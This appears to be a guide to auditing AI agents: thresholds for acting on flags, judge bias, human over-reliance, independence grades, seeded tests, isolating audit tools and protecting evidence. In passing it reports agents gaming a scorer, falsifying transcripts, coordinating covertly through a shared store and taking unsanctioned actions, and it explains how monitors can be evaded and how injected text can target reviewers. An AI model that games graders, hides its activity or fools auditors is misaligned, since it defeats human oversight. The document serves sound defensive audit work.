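The harm from a false alarm about staff depends on how far the person's career has advanced. The National Research Council notes that a false alarm about an applicant usually does much less harm than one about an employee with skills learned on the job. A wrongful suspension can also damage colleagues' morale and make recruitment harder, and an oversight body should include both effects in F.

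OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence for monitoring agents, in which probes of a model's internal activity come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Medical testing also starts with the cheapest and least invasive tests. But as the National Research Council explains, a sequence in which every test must be positive catches fewer real cases than any of its tests alone. If each of four automated layers passes on 90 per cent of the real cases it receives, people will see only 66 per cent of the real cases. A developer that reports the performance of one layer has therefore not shown how well the whole sequence works.

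Old flags should not count indefinitely. Zlotnick notes that evidence about a government's policy in January is a weaker guide to its policy in February, because the government may have changed its mind. A flag on an audit tool also means less after the vendor updates the model, so auditors need to record which version prompted each flag.

### When nobody knows the base rate

This arithmetic depends on how often audit tools are compromised, which nobody knows. The closest available figures vary enormously. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its agents' coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them in deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, not counting anything the monitor missed. By contrast, agents took unsanctioned action in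 8 per cent of the runs in AISI's hacking exercise, and falsified entries in 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated after the Hugging Face attack. These figures suggest that the rate at which audit tools distort results depends strongly on the model and the task, although none of them measures that rate directly. A single figure for all tools would therefore be misleading.

Spy-hunters do not know their base rate either, but they can set rough limits on it. The National Research Council suggests starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, adding estimates for unreported and uncaught spies, and dividing by the number of people with access to secrets. Analysts can then change the assumptions and see which conclusions still hold. The next table shows how many independent flags are needed for suspension at different base rates, with F at 200 and each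 flag multiplying the odds by 5.

| Base rate | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 | A miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The number of flags needed to justify suspension ranges from seven to none, so nobody should present a threshold for it as a scientific result. A milder first response, such as a rerun, is justified across a much wider range of base rates. With M at 1,000, a single flag makes a rerun worthwhile at any base rate above about 1 in 2,500, but makes suspension worthwhile only above about 1 in 26. Auditors who think the true rate lies between those two figures can disagree widely about it and still agree that one flag justifies a rerun but not suspension.

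Fewer flags are needed to justify an alarm when the detector is more accurate. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of ways to detect rogue AI agents, an AI judge caught 95.4 per cent of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 17. Since 8.1 per cent of the test cases were rogue, 60 per cent of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, that share would fall to 15 per cent if 1 in 100 cases were rogue and to 1.7 per cent if 1 in 1,000 were. A simpler detector that looked for fixed patterns caught 86 per cent of rogue cases but also flagged 78 per cent of harmless ones, so a flag from it barely changed the odds that a case was rogue.

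Even a good detector can raise more alarms than an oversight body has time to examine. If nearly all of the 6,400 transcripts that AISI analysed were sound, the AI judge's error rate would produce about 360 false alarms. A body that can examine only 50 alarms should raise the cut-off or add a quick second check, and state how many real cases it expects to miss as a result.

### Suspects who learn the threshold

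These calculations also assume that the suspect is not trying to avoid detection. Suppose a spy learns to beat the polygraph, cutting his chance of failing from 80 to 20 per cent, while loyal employees still fail 16 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, so a failed test is almost no evidence of spying. If the spy's chance of failing drops below 16 per cent, a failed test becomes weak evidence of loyalty. An agency that still used a ratio of 5 would mainly harm loyal staff.

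AI models may adapt in the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face aimed to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. If a reviewer reported only scores of 5 or more, a model with that information could try to score 4. Auditors can make this harder by checking some low-scoring cases at random and by varying when they test. The National Research Council thought polygraph tests were likely to be less effective at known intervals than at unpredictable times. It also expected a test to deter more people if they were unsure of the threshold.

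Keeping thresholds secret is also risky, because Angleton's colleagues could not correct reasoning that he kept from them. An oversight body can hide the exact cut-off from the assessed model but share it, along with the error rates, with supervisors and outside reviewers. It can also look for evidence that a suspect can avoid leaving only by giving up something useful. Hanssen could have stopped searching the FBI's files for his own name, but then he would not have known whether anyone was investigating him.

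### Very high stakes

The cost rule seems to fail when a miss could be catastrophic. If M is 1,000,000 and F is still 200, suspension is worthwhile whenever the probability of influence is above 0.02 per cent. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 already exceeds that, so the rule would mean suspending everyone before any test. Angleton's supporters could have defended his mole hunt in much the same way, because a single mole at the top of the CIA might have done immense damage.

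It is a mistake to raise M, the harm from a miss, and leave F, the harm from a false alarm, unchanged. If auditors suspend all their staff and tools, nobody checks the models, and the disaster becomes more likely. Suppose wrongly withdrawing the only tool able to read the transcripts carries a 2 per cent chance of the same disaster. F is then about 20,000, and the threshold rises from 0.02 per cent to about 2 per cent. Other safeguards might also stop the disaster after a miss, which would reduce M.

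High stakes still justify more checking. An oversight body whose work affects the release of a dangerous model should rerun important checks even without a flag, and should replace a doubtful tool on weak evidence if it has a good substitute. Treating people this way is much harder to defend. The National Research Council saw no scientific basis for measuring all the costs and benefits of polygraph screening on one scale, and did not recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis for setting policy. It thought elected officials or their representatives should make such trade-offs.

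An oversight body can follow that advice by having someone other than the investigators decide, before a case arises, how harmful a false alarm or a missed case would be. It can also restrict some responses regardless of how those harms compare. Under the Energy Department's 2006 rule, for example, the department cannot revoke employees' access solely because they failed a polygraph, however much damage a spy in their position might do.

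## Audit procedures that do not rest on one model

An audit tool that is biased towards the model it assesses may never produce a warning, in which case a threshold for responding to warnings does not help. Researchers have measured this bias in AI judges, the models that score other models' work. They have also measured how readily people accept an AI model's account of a document they could have read themselves. Both effects can be large enough to change an audit's conclusion, so auditors should check their most important findings by at least one method that does not depend on the same model.

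### How much AI judges favour their own family

A judge model may give its own family's work high marks because it is biased or because the work is good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) separated the two explanations in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using tasks that a program could mark. Twelve models wrote code or followed exact instructions, such as avoiding commas, and then judged whether each output met each requirement. The researchers counted how often each judge marked a failed requirement as met. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, while the largest Qwen model showed no clear bias.

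GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 probably compares two fairly small error rates. But an auditor who chose a judge for overall accuracy would have picked the one most biased towards itself. On the instruction-following tasks, most ratios were slightly above 1, and the bias was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

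Judges also favour answers written by other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts, producing 9,312 judgments. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Comparing different judges on the same answers showed that both had a bias of 7.6 points.

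Familiarity may explain part of this, since each token of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as other text. The models in this experiment were old by late 2026. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges. Auditors therefore need to measure the bias in the tool they use.

Where an action appears in a conversation also affects how a model judges it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models and found that they tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a judge five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. Auditors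 can avoid the problem with almost no effort by submitting each item in a new conversation.

### What an AI explanation does to a human reviewer

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI model had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some reviewers could consult the full article, others saw three passages that a search program had picked, and the rest saw an AI model's explanation.

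| What reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Reviewers with the AI explanation were the fastest and just as confident as the others, but they missed more than half of the wrong answers. Reviewers with the passages also saved time but did not miss as many wrong answers, probably because they still had to make the judgement themselves. The researchers had told the explaining model to justify each answer, so a neutral summary would probably do less harm.

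Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

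A summary also sways people more if they see it first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product reviews and an AI summary of such reviews. The summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people saw it first, but by about 0.4 when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Shopping is very different from auditing, but the result suggests auditors can weaken a summary's influence by reading some of the original records first.

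Seeing the AI's answer too early can also spoil a test of the AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations by theme and showed some of them a model's suggestions. Those people chose labels closer to the suggestions, and the model scored higher when the researchers evaluated it against those labels. Auditors who test a tool by reading its labels and deciding whether they agree will overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

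Reviewers cannot judge from their own confidence whether they have missed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, and their confidence stayed the same across tasks even though their success in finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and people using it found errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate.

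### Grading an audit's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor's independence as a yes-or-no matter of money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that AI audits need a finer measure, because an auditor with no financial ties may still use the developer's model to read logs the developer could have changed. They grade an audit separately, from 0 to 3, on who controls the auditor, what the audit tool shares with the assessed model, and who could have altered the evidence.

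| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the audit tool shares with the assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, software tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Software tools, safety filters or hosting, but a different model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | At most a cloud host |
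| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and the tool gets its data separately |

The lowest evidence grade goes to the agent's own account, and the highest goes to records that even the model's provider could not fabricate unnoticed. If a developer will not reveal which components its system uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

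An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only the weakest point. An audit gets 0 if the regulator's auditor uses the developer's model to examine that model's account of itself. METR's inquiry at OpenAI would probably also get 0, because one of the models under investigation read the evidence. The inquiry still produced valuable findings, so the grade is better used as a warning about what to check than as a measure of an audit's worth.

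The lowest grade is also a crude way to rank audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how well different audits would detect the type of fault that each is worst at finding. An internal team with unrelated tools and the strongest evidence would report 51.6 per cent of such faults, but its overall grade is 1 because it belongs to the developer. An audit with a 2 on all three measures would rank higher, although it would report 45.8 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

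These percentages are not measurements, and neither is the paper's most striking figure, which is calculated from assumed parameters. It concerns an internal audit team that checks an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. The team would report only 5.9 per cent of the faults that the first agent had missed, even among the types that leave a trace in the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 per cent of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, so that it catches 9.9 per cent of the faults. They also assume that the team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent catches, which gives 5.9 per cent. When they vary the two assumptions within plausible limits, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. None of these numbers should be quoted as the detection rate of a real audit.

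### How many opinions a panel of models is worth

An obvious remedy for one unreliable judge is to use several. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. When *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated and nine judges count as nine. When *r* is 1, they all make the same errors and count as one. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than two.

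In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases, whereas the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

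Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and people also disagreed about them. But even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Three other sets of questions gave similar results, though none involved reading an agent's transcript.

Choosing judges from different vendors helped little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different vendors. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. Using another vendor's model therefore protects well against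 favouritism but only weakly against errors that models share.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) seems to contradict this. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The results differ mainly because Kohli counted majority votes, which discard a correct minority, while Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it. Auditors searching for faults should therefore combine everything their tools report. This also combines the tools' false alarms, which Litvak did not measure, so a person needs to check the flags against the original records.

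Kohli's formula does not show how many faults every reviewer would miss. Suppose that nine AI auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults, with a correlation of 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander, responding to a critique by Taiko Toeda, calculate that all nine could miss the same 4.6 per cent of faults if there are certain faults that every model misses. If faults instead vary gradually in difficulty, the figure could be 0.9 per cent. Comparing auditors two at a time cannot show which of these cases applies, so researchers would need to test at least three on the same faults.

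### The procedure in order

Auditors should first list the findings that, if wrong, would change the overall conclusion. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans would belong on the list, since it affects how dangerous the agents seem. The exact number that joined the attack matters less, because 600 or 800 would have given readers much the same impression. The list should be short, as each entry will take many hours to check. The team should write it before the results arrive, so that nobody is tempted to leave out a welcome finding.

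Next, a person reads a random sample of the original records without having seen any AI summary. A random number generator should choose the excerpts from all the records, including those the audit tool rated unimportant. The reader notes what each excerpt shows and only then looks at how the tool described it. If the tool's descriptions are consistently milder, as Sol's were in the case METR described, the reader can see the pattern. Sixty excerpts of 5,000 words would take about 20 hours to read.

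Reviewers can use this sample to test the tool's judgement, but it is too small to replace the tool's search. A problem that appears in one excerpt in ten is almost certain to turn up in a sample of 60, while one that appears in one excerpt in 1,000 has only a 6 per cent chance. After the first reading, reviewers can use the tool to look for rare problems, preferably by having it point to passages instead of giving verdicts.

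Blind reading also requires access to the records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI-powered summaries could give auditors information too sensitive to share directly. Auditors who receive only a summary cannot check it independently. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting a few members of the audit team see sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, which would allow at least one person to read a sample.

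Someone who has not seen the first result then repeats the key steps with another vendor's model or with a fixed program, which applies the same written rules every time. A program is best for counts, dates and exact matches. It doesn't have a model's blind spots, but it may use the same incomplete data, and it finds only what its author wrote it to find. Questions about motive need a person or another model. If the two results differ, someone should check the original record, and the report should mention the disagreement.

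Whoever repeats the work should also record a verdict before hearing the assessed model's explanation. In the experiment in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, AI auditors sometimes dropped a sound objection after hearing a reply with no new evidence. The essay proposes that an auditor should drop an objection only if new evidence answers it or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. Its author worries that this is too strict, since a better argument about the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. Auditors can allow for that by keeping both verdicts and recording the reason for the change.

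In a seeded test, someone outside the audit team plants known faults in copies of real records, mixes the altered copies with clean ones and keeps the answers secret. After the tools and human reviewers have examined the records, this person counts the misses and false alarms and makes sure no planted fault reaches the audit's findings.

Finally, a named person signs the conclusion. Ghanem and Al-Bander want this person to be able to withhold the opinion, and would let AI systems supply evidence but never issue the opinion. A signature adds little if the signatory has read only a summary, so the report should state which records the signatory read, which steps the team repeated and how often its tools erred in the seeded test. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the developer a chance to correct factual errors. If the developer does this after the team has recorded its findings, the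 signatory can see what the corrections changed.

### What a seeded test can prove

If an audit tool finds all 60 faults that a colleague planted, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. A tool that misses one fault in 20 has a 4.6 per cent chance of finding all 60 (0.95 to the power of 60). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after no misses is 3 divided by the number of cases. To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, auditors therefore need about 300 cases without a miss.

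A seeded test also needs clean cases, because a tool that flagged everything would never miss a fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that tested its own tool on 60 clean cases and got no false flags. By the same arithmetic, the tool's false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

These limits assume that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the 60 faults are ten faults, each in six slightly different versions, and that results for versions of the same fault have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for panels, six versions are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent cases, so the whole test is equivalent to about 17. The true miss rate could then be as high as 16 per cent.

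Auditors need many more cases to find out whether a tool favours its own family. Suppose it misses 12 of 100 faults in its own family's work and 6 of 100 in the work of other models. If the true rate were 9 per cent for both groups, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one test in six. If it misses 48 of 400 and 24 of 400, the rates are the same, but chance would produce such a gap in fewer than one test in 200. The larger test suggests that the true difference is between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

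Even then, the faults in the family's work might be harder to find, which could explain the difference without favouritism. Auditors can check this by giving the same 800 cases to another vendor's model, much as Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. If the other model also misses about twice as many faults in the family's work, those faults are probably harder to find. If it misses about the same number in each group, the original tool is probably biased.

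A test of an audit tool should resemble the tool's ordinary work as closely as possible. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked financial summaries against company filings. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per summary. At an error rate of 2 per cent, three in four reviews included no checks. An audit tool that expects a test full of faults may therefore be much more careful than usual. Auditors should give the tool its normal instructions and keep planted faults fairly rare.

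All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's experiment were omissions, where information had disappeared from the paper. A seeded test for auditors should therefore include missing log entries and unreported test runs as well as false statements. Khullar and colleagues found that tests with fixed examples can overstate how well a tool judges work it has just produced. If auditors use a tool in that way, some of the planted faults should come from its own fresh output.

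### Costs and limits

Planting 800 realistic faults could take experts weeks. An oversight body can spread this work over several audits if the vendor does not change the model in the meantime. A team with only a few days should at least use fresh conversations and read a small random sample before reading any summaries. It can also plant 60 faults, which would reveal a very unreliable tool but not a modest bias.

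Reviewers can miss the same faults even if they share no components. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists explained such results by noting that some problems are hard for everyone. People and AI models may also find the same problems hard, and changing vendors will not remove these shared difficulties. An audit report should therefore list the kinds of fault its seeded test covered, because a low miss rate on those kinds is weak evidence about other kinds.

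## Isolating audit tools and protecting the evidence

A seeded test proves little if the assessed model has learned the answers, and an altered log will mislead even a careful reader. Auditors can reduce both risks by controlling where the audit tool runs, what it can read and who can see their questions. But each restriction makes the audit more expensive, slower or less capable, so a small team has to decide which ones it needs.

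### Where to run the tool

The simplest choice is for auditors to use the same service as the developer's paying customers. They get a leading model without buying hardware, but every question passes through the developer's machines. The developer can often recognise auditors by their account or unusual volume of requests. It can also change the model or its filters without telling them.

Auditors who work on the developer's premises give up any anonymity but may get better evidence. At OpenAI, METR's investigators read raw reasoning that customers never see and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agents' message board was part of a store of about 20 million entries. The investigators worked directly only with the 1.2 million entries whose names began with "zz", the agents' usual prefix for messages, and had to examine the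 rest through an OpenAI researcher.

Auditors can also build their own environment and connect it to a company's model over the internet. METR (2026) says its staff reach models through a private network, where an internal gateway checks permission for every request. An outside firm examined the platform's security for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, a type of report that assesses the design of security controls on one date, not how well they work over time. The auditors control the files and logs in such an environment, but the company still sees whatever they send to its model.

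Only a downloadable model on the auditors' own machines keeps the questions entirely private.

| Where the tool runs | Who can see the questions | Who can change the model | Can the developer recognise the auditors? | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary service | The developer | The developer | Usually | None, unless filters block the material |
| Developer's premises | The developer | The developer | Yes | None, and the developer may remove filters |
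| Auditors' environment, using a vendor's model | The vendor | The vendor | Usually, if it is also the vendor | None, but the set-up takes work |
| Downloadable model on the auditors' machines | Only the auditors | Only the auditors | No | Roughly three to seven months, more on some tests |

Control also depends on who pays. Adan and colleagues count free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. In the projects and joint tests they studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. Auditors who accept free credits should therefore keep enough money to finish the most important checks elsewhere.

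### How far downloadable models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the general ability of downloadable and closed models on 3 December. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the best public closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had measured four to seven months for a model released in June, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Auditors should expect the larger gap, because an audit is more like a private test in that the model cannot have practised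 on it.

A tool that is a few months behind may still be adequate. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on one widely used index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. An auditor can therefore now download a model that outscores Astra, which is newer than the OpenAI model METR used in August. The index does not measure how well a model reads transcripts, so auditors should give the candidates the same seeded test before choosing.

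Hardware may be a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to four bits each, they occupy about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary workstation has. Smaller models are cheaper, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that those able to run on a consumer graphics card matched earlier frontier performance within a year or less.

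Downloadable models may also be less likely to refuse audit work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in one evaluation. That is worrying for public safety but useful to an auditor who has to read hacking transcripts.

Auditors still have to check where a downloaded model came from. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so an auditor who used it to assess K3 would risk errors caused by the two models' shared origin.

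### Separating the tool from what it examines

Auditors should fix the model version and record it before they ask the first question. For a downloaded model, they can compute a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. For an online service, they can request a dated version and repeat a few control questions each day to see whether the answers change more than usual.

Auditors need to record more than the name of the model they use, because one name can cover several versions. OpenAI, for example, gave METR's investigators access to Sol with its hacking filters, Sol without them and a "rail-free" version. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors record the filters and rules actually loaded when the tool runs. This record would also help later readers tell whether a finding still stands, since Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when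 an important assumption behind them stops being true.

Auditors should next limit the tool's files and permissions. A tool that counts failed tests needs a read-only copy of the test logs, but not access to the internet, staff email or the draft report. The CIA did the opposite when it let Golitsyn search its personnel files for moles. Auditors should also keep passwords out of the tool's reach. In an August account of two security incidents, METR (2026) describes an attacker who found a researcher's AI agent on an exposed web server and asked it for its API key, the code that authorises use of a vendor's models. A separate gateway should add the key after each request leaves the tool, so that the tool never has a key to reveal.

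Permissions work only if staff label the data correctly. In May 2026, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to queries from the internet. The database was supposed to hold results only from public models, but it also held some sensitive data from other models. METR found no sign that attackers had read that data.

Auditors should make sure that their tools treat everything the assessed model wrote as data, never as instructions. A transcript might contain the sentence "Reviewers have already approved this run", and an audit tool might accept it as true. Rein argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that auditors should treat an AI system's reasoning and outputs as untrusted, and should protect the software that records and displays them, because it is critical to security.

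Auditors can mark where the transcript begins and ends and tell the tool to ignore any commands inside it. Since a model may obey one anyway, they should also limit what the tool can do. For example, they could allow it to return only a passage number, a category and a score, and have an ordinary program reject anything else. The tool could still give a wrong score, but it could not delete a file or send a message. If a transcript contains text aimed at a reviewer, auditors should report it as a finding.

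Auditors need to keep audit plans and seeded answers away from the developer and out of its training data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got their ideas about the scorer from the published paper on ExploitGym. Auditors can publish their general method but keep the planted faults private. They should store the answers where the audit tool cannot reach them. They should also mark the results with a program on their own computer, because using the developer's model would reveal the answers.

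The contract should forbid the developer from training on the auditors' questions. A unique string of characters in every test file can help a cooperative developer filter those files out of its training data. If a later model can complete the string, the auditors know that the files have leaked, but the files may have leaked even if it can't.

Each check should start without any memory of the last one. A new conversation is not enough if the tool can still read its old notes or temporary files. OpenAI ran its ExploitGym agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but they all downloaded software through one shared store that did not keep users' activity apart. The agents noticed one another's downloads and began to leave messages in the store. Auditors should give each copy of a tool its own storage and the same short written briefing.

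### What each grade of evidence can reveal

Isolating an audit tool protects the tool, but the records it reads may already be false. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence, starting with the model's own account, then logs that the provider keeps, then signed records with an outside witness, and finally records from verified hardware.

An outside witness makes later changes to the records detectable. The provider's software signs each record and computes its digest, then combines all the digests into one short code, which it sends to the witness. If someone changes a record on Tuesday, the recalculated code will no longer match the one the witness received on Monday. But the witness cannot tell whether the original record was true.

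Verified hardware addresses part of that problem. A special processor runs the agent's software in a protected area and issues a signed statement identifying exactly which software is running. The auditor compares this with the published version and checks that the key used to sign the records belongs to that software. This prevents a provider from inventing a record elsewhere and passing it off as the agent's.

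| Alteration | Model's own account | Provider's logs | Signed and witnessed records | Verified hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its record | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| The operator or host rewrites the log | Hidden | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed |
| The provider rewrites a record later | Hidden | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed |
| The provider invents a record before signing it | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Revealed |
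| Someone breaks the hardware's own security | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The table assumes that the agent cannot influence what the recording software receives. A signature would have preserved the false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts. Verified hardware has a similar limit, because it proves which software ran but not that the software worked correctly.

For most audits, moving from provider logs to witnessed records brings the biggest practical gain. Ghanem and Al-Bander model four types of fault, two of which leave no usable trace in ordinary logs. Witnessed records make both detectable. Adding verified hardware doesn't further improve detection of any of the four, and it is essential only if the provider might fabricate records from the start. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a small oversight body can reasonably ask for a witness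 before asking for verified hardware.

### Authentic but incomplete records

A genuine record may be incomplete. OpenAI assured METR that its transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. But most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset, and some appeared to stop early.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to carry a declared scope, which states whether the recording finished, which larger group the record came from, and what its makers left out and why. For METR's largest set of transcripts, the declaration might read:

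- The set contains 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. Many lack some activity.
- OpenAI selected them by searching for the address of the main message board.
- The search left out agents that communicated only by other means.

This shows readers that the set is good evidence about the main board but weaker evidence about agents' secret communication in general. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule, a record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about the part it shows. Jurkovic and colleagues follow the spirit of this rule by stating at the start of their review that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

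Crude checks, such as comparing only file sizes, can also miss changes. In the survey of web addresses that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 298 pages changed between two readings, but 294 of them stayed the same length.

### A two-week audit on a modest budget

Suppose three auditors have two weeks and a $10,000 computing budget to find out whether a company's programming agent hides failed tests from users. The company has given them 400 of the agent's transcripts, averaging 500,000 tokens each. Their contract allows them to use the company's own service or machines they control, but not another AI vendor's service.

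The auditors run the broad search on the company's service. The company already has the transcripts, so it learns only the auditors' questions, and they can disguise their main interest by asking about several kinds of behaviour. Willison gives the October 2026 price of GPT-6.1 Sol as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, four searches of all 200 million tokens would cost $1,600, plus $200 if the tool writes 20 million tokens of notes.

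The auditors use a downloadable model from another family for the findings that could change their conclusion. They need two large rented servers, at an assumed $40 an hour each. Three days cost $5,760, while two weeks would cost about $26,900. In three days, the model can reread 60 transcripts, half of them the most suspicious from the first search and half chosen at random from the others. The auditors rent from a cloud company with no stake in the developer, since a host may be able to see what runs on its machines. The total is $7,560, which leaves some money for reruns.

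Two other protections take little money or effort. The auditors keep the seeded answers on a laptop that never goes online. On the day the transcripts arrive, they also compute a cryptographic hash of each one and send the list to an outside lawyer. The hashes can expose changes made after that day but not before it, so the auditors ask the company's billing department how many times the agent ran in the period. If the billing records show 460 runs and the company supplied 400 transcripts, it has to explain why 60 are missing.

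The auditors skip the other precautions. Verified hardware cannot improve logs that already exist, and codenames would be pointless because everyone involved knows which agent they are auditing. The auditors also use ordinary software to draw charts from figures they have already checked.

### How isolation goes wrong

Auditors can isolate a tool so thoroughly that it finds very little. Suppose a leading model finds 90 of 100 planted faults and a weaker, private model finds 60. The private model is the better choice only if influence would make the leading model miss more than a third of the faults it would otherwise find. Auditors who have no reason to expect such strong influence should search with the leading model and use the private one as a check. If the private model finds too few of the planted faults, they should spend the money on human readers instead.

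Inconvenient rules can also push staff towards unsafe alternatives. METR tries to keep restrictions light for researchers who handle less sensitive data, but the API key stolen in March 2026 was on a researcher's personal server, outside METR's systems. A flaw in an app written largely by AI had silently switched off the login check. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of model credits.

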